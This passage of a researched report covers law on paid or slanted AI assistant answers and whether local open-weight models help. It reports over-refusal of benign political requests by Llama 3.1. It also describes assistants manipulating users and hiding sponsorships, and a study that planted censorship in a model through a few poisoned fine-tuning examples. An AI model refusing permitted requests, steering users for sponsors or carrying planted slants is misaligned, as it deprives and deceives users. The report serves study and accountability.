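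Every participant talked to a manipulative assistant, so the experiment didn't test how false alarms would affect people getting honest advice. A working version would also need to detect more than pressure such as flattery, urgency or false authority. The assistant in Li's experiment steered simulated users without any of these, by asking a question that left out what they cared about most.

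## What the law requires of paid and slanted answers

Whether a company breaks the law when its assistant steers users depends mostly on who gains and what the company has disclosed. The table gives short answers for four cases, though each has complications.

| What the assistant does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a labeled Dell ad below its answer | Legal if people can recognize the ad | Legal, with extra duties for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
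| Recommends a Dell because Dell paid, without disclosing it | Almost certainly illegal | Illegal |
| Recommends a laptop that its own operator sells | Legal unless the operator presents the advice as independent | Usually legal, with stricter rules for some very large companies |
| Describes a tax reform the way its owner sees it | Legal, and probably protected as free speech | Mostly legal, though the largest services must assess risks to elections |

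### The American ban on deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Hiding that something is an ad can break this rule. In a 2015 policy statement on native advertising, the FTC said that an ad that looks like an article can be deceptive even if every claim about the product is true. It also applies the rule to rankings that look objective but depend on payment, as Wu and colleagues point out. In 2020 it acted against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and called its information unbiased while selling lenders better positions in its rankings. LendEDU settled for $350,000.

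An assistant that takes money to recommend a Dell and doesn't disclose it is doing much the same thing. FTC staff wrote in a 2023 blog post that people should know when an AI product steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. Intent doesn't matter, so a travel site couldn't defend itself by blaming the model if its assistant left out a sponsorship, as models often did in the flight experiments.

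Section 5 also covers broken promises. OpenAI didn't have to promise that ChatGPT's answers would be independent, but because it did, the FTC could treat paid influence on them as a false claim about the product. This threat is limited because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 unless the company has also broken a more specific rule.

Few American rules deal specifically with ads in chatbots. Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about such ads in January 2026, but his letter created no legal duties. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, asking seven companies how they make money from users' engagement. A 2025 Utah law requires operators of mental health chatbots to label ads within a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind them, and bars them from using what people type to choose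 ads for other products. The law probably doesn't cover a general assistant like ChatGPT, even when a user discusses a personal problem such as a divorce.

### What European law adds

The trade site Net Influencer explains that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits hidden advertising and counts free products as payment. Since 2022, the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair has also included showing search results without disclosing ads or payments for a higher ranking. A regulator who relies on the blacklist doesn't have to show that the practice changed anyone's choice.

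The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the existing blacklist. It is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it. The new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some violations.

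The Digital Services Act (DSA) is already in force and puts the heaviest duties on the largest services. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*).

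From January 2027, OpenAI will have to publish a searchable archive of its ads, undergo independent audits, and offer a non-profiling version of any recommender system. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI's assessment of those risks must cover its advertising system. The archive would help researchers test whether advertising affects the answers. The Commission has enforced the archive requirement against X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, partly over the poor quality of its ad archive.

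The DSA's main rule on labeling ads applies to "online platforms," such as social networks and marketplaces, which the Act treats separately from search engines. The legal duty to label ChatGPT's ads in Europe therefore seems to come mainly from consumer law.

### Whether an answer is a search result

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that may return results in any format. A paragraph of advice based on web pages therefore counts as a search result. But ChatGPT often answers without searching, and an answer based only on what it learned in training is harder to call a search result.

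The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service." According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function on its own. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of plain chat anyway, because it is a system related to search.

The definition hardly matters for a secretly paid Dell recommendation. The blacklist's ban on undisclosed paid ranking would fit well if the answer came from a web search, and the general ban on hidden advertising would still apply if it came from training. The definition matters more for the DSA's requirements on audits and data access, which apply only to designated services. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that two Italian authorities disagreed about whether AI agents even belong to the DSA's basic category of "intermediary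 services".

### When the label is honest and the persuasion works

A label can satisfy the law and still, as the book experiment suggests, do little to protect users. Under American law, a clear label largely defeats a claim of deception, provided the sales pitch is true. The FTC could still call the practice unfair, but it would have to show that the practice caused substantial injury, that people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. That would be hard to show if the shopper saw the word "Sponsored" and bought the product anyway.

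European consumer law goes somewhat further, because a labeled practice can still be unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts what people buy. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulation by AI systems, a ban that has applied since February 2025. To show a violation, a regulator has to establish each of the following:

- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
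- these appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision;
- people took a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken;
- this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The Act's requirement of significant harm would exclude most sponsored persuasion. The chatbot that told people to choose sponsored books clearly changed their decisions, but buying a $7 novel does not cause significant harm. Overpaying $750 for a flight might count for a warehouse worker, though probably not for a surgeon. Payday loans are the strongest case, since the Act separately bans exploiting a person's social or economic situation in a way that causes significant harm. A loss of $5 each for a million users is a less clear case. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

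The Digital Fairness Act would set a lower threshold. Its Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior, without requiring proof of significant harm. Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's sentences count as part of its "interface."

The proposal does less about ads based on what people confide. The Commission's impact assessment favored a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, but the proposed text covers only minors and sensitive categories of data, such as health. A mattress ad aimed at someone whose marriage has just ended might still be legal. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Companies would mostly have to let users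 turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

### The operator's own products

In both the United States and Europe, a shop's assistant may recommend the shop's own laptops, since customers know whose website they are using. The legal risk increases if the operator presents the assistant as neutral. A 2024 FTC rule forbids a business from falsely presenting a website or organization it controls as a source of independent opinions about products that include its own. The FTC can seek fines for each violation. The rule was aimed at fake review sites, so applying it to an assistant would be new.

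Favoring one's own products is mainly a matter for competition law, which usually applies only to companies with market power. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products above rivals' products. The Act lists search engines among the services it covers, but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think designating ChatGPT under the Act no longer looks far-fetched. Even if it were designated, an answer that names only one product would contain no ranking to check.

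In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 CERRE paper, the law professor Christoph Busch warns that a merchant running a shopping agent has a reason to make it steer purchases towards the merchant's own products, possibly without the customer seeing it. He adds that EU law protects people from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that shop for them. The Digital Fairness Act includes rules on AI agents, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, but she leaves their analysis for later.

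### When the operator and the developer differ

A travel site that rents a model and adds a sponsorship line is the business dealing with the customer, so consumer law applies to it first. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Courts in the United States and the EU don't have to follow that decision, but they would probably find its reasoning persuasive.

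The developer is harder to hold responsible. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that the company had given others the means to deceive. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers both companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them, so a European regulator could in principle pursue either. Busch finds that existing rules give little guidance on how the customer, the agent's provider and the seller should share a loss from an agent's purchase.

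This leaves a gap for steering through training. A travel site or shop that rented a model might mislead its customers without knowing it if the developer had trained the model to prefer Dell. Only the developer could explain the model's preference, and the developer might have no direct relationship with those customers.

### Why political slant is nearly unregulated

Consumer law applies to commercial practices, so it may not cover an owner who wants an assistant to share his view of a tax reform but isn't selling anything. In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what the government can demand. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about what to show as expression, and wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers slanted. In 2014, a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by pro-democracy activists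 who accused Baidu, the Chinese search company, of leaving their writings out of its results. He held that the First Amendment protected those editorial choices.

Chatbots may not get quite the same protection. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether an AI system's choices count as anyone's expression when no person has decided what it should favor. On that reasoning, an owner who deliberately wrote his politics into the system prompt might have a stronger free-speech defense than a company whose model had picked up a slant by accident.

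The government has more freedom when it buys AI than when it regulates it, as in the US order on "woke AI." It can also require factual disclosures in commercial advertising, so requiring a label on a Dell ad raises few constitutional problems, whereas requiring balanced answers about abortion would raise many.

The United States once imposed such a duty on broadcasters. From 1949 to 1987, the fairness doctrine required them to cover public issues and include opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine because radio frequencies were scarce. In the 1960s, Democratic operatives used complaints under it to pressure right-wing radio stations. China's chatbot rules are a much harsher example of a government enforcing its own slant. Even a well-meant law against slant needs an official to decide what is neutral, and that official will usually work for a government that the assistant's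 answers may criticize.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, fully in effect since October 2025, requires labels that name the sponsor and restricts the use of personal data for targeting. It would apply if a party paid xAI to have Grok praise its candidate, but it is less clear whether it would apply if Musk ordered the same praise without payment. The regulation's definition of political advertising includes messages that a company produces in-house to influence a vote, but a general slant in an assistant's answers would be hard to fit into that definition.

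The DSA requires the largest services to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism. This could cover a slanted assistant, including one inside another service. A Commission source told Agence Europe that an assistant built into a social network would be treated differently from ChatGPT. Grok is part of X, which the EU designated as one of the largest services in 2023. But the DSA doesn't require neutral answers, so a company could assess the risk, adopt some safeguards and still have a slanted assistant.

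### A duty of loyalty to the user

Disclosure rules let a company work against its users as long as it tells them. Some legal scholars want a stricter standard. Jack Balkin of Yale has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries," with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, under which a company may not use people's data or design its products in ways that conflict with their best interests. In Europe, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, proposes something similar within consumer law. The law would state explicitly that a company breaches professional diligence if it exploits its digital advantage over its customers, or their vulnerability.

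In the flight experiments, a duty of loyalty would forbid recommending the expensive flight based on the airline's sponsorship, even if the site disclosed it. The duty would plainly forbid recommending payday loans to people who need insulin. It would probably allow a labeled ad below the answer, unless the company chose the ad to exploit a weakness the user had revealed.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of an advertising company already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. They also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy without changing their business model. Someone's best interests are also hard to determine. A student, for example, may prefer a better screen to a longer battery life. Nor can a court easily tell an honest misjudgment from disloyalty. A strict duty would also make little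 sense for a shop, whose customers don't expect it to recommend a competitor.

Financial regulation offers one answer to the last objection. In the EU, an investment adviser who claims to be independent may not keep commissions from the companies whose products it recommends, while other advisers may take them under certain conditions. A similar rule for assistants would let Acme's chatbot promote Acme's laptops but forbid any assistant sold as impartial from taking money for its recommendations. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because an auditor could look for payments instead of judging whether each answer was good for the user. The rule would not stop owners from slanting answers toward their own politics, because no money changes hands. In those cases a court would have to decide, for example, which account of a tax reform was loyal to the reader.

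## Are locally run open models a check?

Someone who doesn't trust a company to leave its assistant's answers alone, and doesn't expect the law to force it to, can run an open-weight model on their own computer. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Software on the computer uses them to generate answers, so no company takes part in the conversation.

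### The case for running a model at home

When a model runs on a home computer, no operator writes the system prompt and no advertising system reads what the user tells it. Nobody else can change the instructions overnight, as someone at xAI did with Grok. Anyone can also test the model as often as they like, without a company recognizing the tester and giving less slanted answers.

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied how users make this case on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They list "autonomy, experimentation, and resistance to platform instability" among the users' motives, and members also care about privacy and dislike censorship. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), a comparison for political scientists who use models to classify texts, gives researchers a further reason,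 arguing that local models "make exact model versions easier to preserve and track."

Running an open model locally avoids a problem that Maier and colleagues ran into. GPT-4o recommended sponsored flights less often in their test than in the original one. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name, and they call it "a moving target."

People who download a model can also run tests that some hosted assistants don't allow. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for every topic a model refuses to discuss. Their method requires the tester to write the first words of the model's reply. Nobody can stop testers from doing this on a downloaded model, but among companies with hosted models, Anthropic allowed it at the time while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not.

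Advocates also argue that users' ability to leave restrains the companies, even if few do. The pressure probably comes less from home users than from rival businesses, which can build an ad-free assistant on someone else's open-weight model without paying to train one. But those rivals also write system prompts, and Maier and colleagues found that open-weight models follow a sponsor's instructions about as readily as hosted ones do.

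### What changes at each point

| Where someone can steer the answer | What running locally removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | Any slant in the text |
| Post-training | Nothing, unless somebody retrains the model | The developer's preferences and refusals |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions | Default instructions in the app or model file, which users can usually change |
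| Retrieval | Paid ranking by the assistant's company | The search engine's ranking and manipulated web pages |
| Generation | Paid changes to the wording | Whatever the app does, if its code is secret |
| Screen | The company's ads | Ads from the app or its tools |

A local model without web access has no information about a laptop that came out last month. If the student who wants a laptop gives the model web access, the search terms leave the computer, and the model may retrieve the same planted reviews that ChatGPT would have retrieved.

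A local model may even be easier to mislead. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Other open models may not share this weakness, but anyone who lets a local model browse the web should consider the risk when choosing one.

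### What stays in the weights

Most of the evidence on what steering is built into downloaded models comes from Chinese models. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested the released version of DeepSeek's R1. The team first had to separate political censorship from ordinary caution, because one of OpenAI's models also refused about 83 percent of an existing list of questions on subjects sensitive in China, and many of those questions asked for something harmful. The team therefore collected new questions and removed any that two OpenAI models or one of Meta's flagged as unsafe. This left 10,030 questions that R1 censored and the other models did not.

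To see how much of a subject R1 avoids, they then asked it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. It censored all 30 answers on 66 of the topics.

Refusals made up only 2.7 percent of the censored answers in the larger collection. The rest were fluent statements of the Chinese government's position. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 said that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. R1 gave these answers without the visible reasoning it normally writes first. An attentive user could notice that it is missing, unless the app hides the reasoning.

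False answers are even harder to spot. Pan and Xu quote a Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. They rated about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for models from outside China.

Running a model locally removes a second layer of censorship that the company adds on its servers. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter in its official web chat. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) found a related pattern with questions about companies' annual reports. Filters in Chinese models blocked 0.08 percent of the attempts, and whether a question was blocked depended as much on how the model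 was accessed as on the model itself.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max produced error messages, probably because a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Nobody outside Alibaba can check how the model would have answered without the filter, because the company hasn't released its parameters.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a restriction in a model's parameters remains wherever the model is run, whereas a filter on a company's server affects only that company's service. In its tests of ten models, Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or invented country, and the gap appeared among open-weight models too. Requests to mobilize people drew more refusals even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.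 This fits older research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate some criticism but suppress collective action.

The amount of censorship a user encounters depends on the language and the task. R1 censored nearly all of the 10,030 questions in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. But it showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarize or translate articles that Chinese censors had deleted, so it may be safer for working with text the user supplies than for answering questions from memory.

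CAISI tested whether models repeated government claims as well as whether they refused to answer. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates are less striking than that ratio. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed them in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." But its findings on language agree with the academic ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used a larger set of questions, found that Moonshot's model echoed about 26 percent of party talking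 points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

American open models also refuse some political requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like R1, refused politically sensitive requests that showed almost no harmful intent. Meta may simply have trained the model to be too cautious, but people who run it locally still get the refusals.

### Attempts to remove the censorship

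People who download a model can retrain it. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 named after the year of American independence. On its *R1 1776* page, Perplexity describes the model as free of party censorship and promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information." The company had identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. It then tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 questions.

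R1 1776 answered all 10,030 of the questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer, and had two OpenAI models judge which answer was more accurate for 600 questions. One judge chose the original R1's answer in 58 percent of cases and the other in 62.5 percent. One of R1 1776's answers contained two false claims about the dissident Qin Yongmin: that he was a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and that he co-wrote the manifesto Charter 08.

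No person checked the 600 verdicts, and a preference for one answer doesn't show how many errors the other contains. Still, the example is a reason not to assume a model is truthful because it no longer refuses, since retraining may give it a dissident's tone without teaching it any history.

Rager and colleagues found a different gap in a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. They tested a full-precision copy, which uses 16 bits per parameter, and a compressed copy, which uses 8. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of China-related topics that the full-precision copy discussed. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision copy described the protests, while the compressed copy's response was an apology and a statement that it couldn't answer.

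Compressing a model by rounding its parameters is supposed to save memory and leave behavior much the same, but here it seems to have undone part of the retraining. Perplexity had evaluated the full version but, as a company engineer confirmed, was serving customers the compressed one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Home users nearly always run compressed copies, often at 4 bits, so a developer's test results may not apply to the copies they run.

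### Copies that somebody has changed

Retraining can add censorship as easily as remove it. Naseh and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model on a standard set of 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The retrained model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, or 95.5 percent. When the planted answers were all the same flat refusal, ten were enough to reach 98.5 percent.

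Ordinary quality tests would not have exposed this. The model with 30 planted answers scored 81.2 percent on a set of 500 math problems, compared with 84.6 percent for a model without any, and it scored slightly higher than that model on hard science questions. As side effects, the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated questions.

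The researchers planted a political position, but a laptop maker could presumably plant a preference for its own laptops in the same way and upload the result as a faster or friendlier version of a popular model. It wouldn't have to hack anything, since sharing retrained models is normal. Users can avoid most of this risk by downloading the model from the developer's own page and checking that the file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) matches the one the developer publishes. Neither step protects them from a bias that the developer itself trained into the model.

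### Open weights and open training

Someone who has only a model's parameters can ask it questions but can't look up where its answers come from. Members of r/LocalLLaMA disagree about whether a model released with only its parameters should be called open. Lee and colleagues describe purists, some of whom want the training data and code so that others could rebuild the model, and pragmatists, who accept any release they can use.

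OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center, come with their training data and code as well as their parameters. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta release their models' parameters but not most of their training data.

Researchers can use public training data to check how well a search finds the topics a model refuses. Tulu 3, also from the Allen Institute, is a Llama model retrained on public data that lists 36 kinds of request the model should decline. Rager and colleagues' search method found about five in six of these. They had no such list for DeepSeek, so they couldn't tell how many topics their search had missed. They also couldn't tell whether a developer had intended a given refusal or the model had learned it by accident.

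Waight and colleagues also needed public data to measure how much state media appears in training text. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection drawn mostly from the web, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have removed little of the material.

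Even an open model's behavior can be hard to explain. With public training data, Parikh still couldn't establish why some models favored certain brands. Rebuilding a model to test a suspicion takes a data center, so in practice the public relies on a few well-funded laboratories to check.

### What it takes

The main obstacle at home is memory. A model needs roughly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

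| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Running a model takes memory for its parameters and some more for the conversation. A good gaming computer can run a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, while a trillion-parameter model needs a server.

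Anyone who runs "DeepSeek R1" on an ordinary home computer almost certainly has one of its six smaller versions. These are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on about 800,000 examples. Researchers disagree about how censored they are. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3 percent of answers from any of the six, while Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version refused nearly the whole range of Chinese political topics. Differences in how the two teams chose and asked their questions may explain some of the gap, but neither result is a safe substitute for testing one's own copy.

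Smaller models are also less capable, and even the largest open ones trail the best hosted models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier, though DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI ran V4 Pro on data-center chips, so models that fit on a home computer are presumably further behind.

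The gap matters less for simple work. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, local models often came close to hosted ones on 34 tasks, such as judging a text's topic or tone. In Spörer's test of 20 models on annual reports, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came third, behind two Claude models, but it is far too large to run on a home computer.

There seems to be no reliable count of people who run models at home. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, but one company can download a model many times, and many downloaded models may never be used. On the forum r/LocalLLaMA, 61,408 people commented in just under two years. Many home users never comment, and some commenters may not run a model, but that number is tiny compared with the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week. Lee and colleagues found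 that confusing software puts people off running models locally, as does the better performance of hosted models, for instance in languages other than English.

### Using local models for comparison

A person can keep using a hosted assistant and consult local models only for a second opinion. For example, the student could ask ChatGPT whether to buy a certain Dell or a certain Lenovo, and then ask OLMo and one of Alibaba's Qwen models the same question.

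The two local models should have different origins, which can't be judged by name alone. Llama and the Llama-based version of R1, for example, started as the same model. The student should use the same words in the same language each time, because some models change their answers with the language. When Barmettler put Swiss referenda to models in four languages, GPT-5.4 answered consistently 98 percent of the time and Mistral's model only 50 percent. The student should also start new conversations with memory turned off, paste the same reviews into all three models, and ask each about ten times. Supplying the reviews makes up for the local models' older knowledge and stops differences in web search from affecting the result.

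| Result | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT differs from both local models | A sponsor or owner, but also different training or better judgment |
| One local model differs from the other two | That model's training, censorship or mistakes |
| All three differ | No clear answer, or models that are guessing |
| All three agree | A sound answer, or a slant they share |

Suppose ChatGPT picks the Dell in 8 of 10 answers, OLMo in 3 and Qwen in 2. If all three were equally likely to pick it, a gap this large between ChatGPT and the other two would come up less than 1 percent of the time. The difference is probably real, but it isn't evidence of payment, since models favor different brands even when nobody pays. It does give the student a reason to check ChatGPT's argument. If that argument relies on the Dell's battery life, the student can compare the figure with the reviews.

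The comparison works better for tracking changes. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the Dell in 20 percent of answers in March and 35 percent in June, after Dell has both started advertising and released a better version. A tester could give an unchanged local model the March reviews and then the June ones. If its rate rises from 25 to 37 percent, the rise can't come from a new sponsor or an update, so the reviews alone can move a model by 12 points. That leaves only about 3 of ChatGPT's 15 points unexplained, a difference that would mean little because the two models may react differently to the same reviews.

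On political questions, disagreement between models is often more informative. If ChatGPT and OLMo describe the killings around Tiananmen Square and Qwen's answer is about something else, the student has reason to suspect that Qwen's answers on the topic are restricted. If OLMo and Qwen describe a tax reform in similar terms and Grok's account is much friendlier to one party, the owner's views may be the reason. The student can then ask each model which facts the others left out.

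Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. If three models each had an independent 20 percent chance of repeating a slanted account, all three would repeat it in only 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three had learned it from the same text, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. Models resemble one another politically. On Barmettler's questionnaire, leading models from 19 families had an average agreement score of 92.3 percent with each other, while Swiss politicians from the same party scored 88.6 percent. There was no detectable difference in position between open and closed models.

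A small amount of shared training text can slant models' answers. Waight and colleagues gave an open-weight Llama model extra training on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers in Chinese then favored China's government more than the original model's did in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Hosted models were evidently trained on such articles too, since the commercial ones the team tested could complete between 3 and almost 10 percent of distinctive state-media phrases from memory. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found substantially higher rates in newer models.

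Where a government controls most of what people write about a subject, three matching answers may all come from its press office. The student can also ask again in another language, which takes little effort and will make the models draw more on other sources. If the answers still agree, the student should check a document that no model wrote, such as the text of the tax law.
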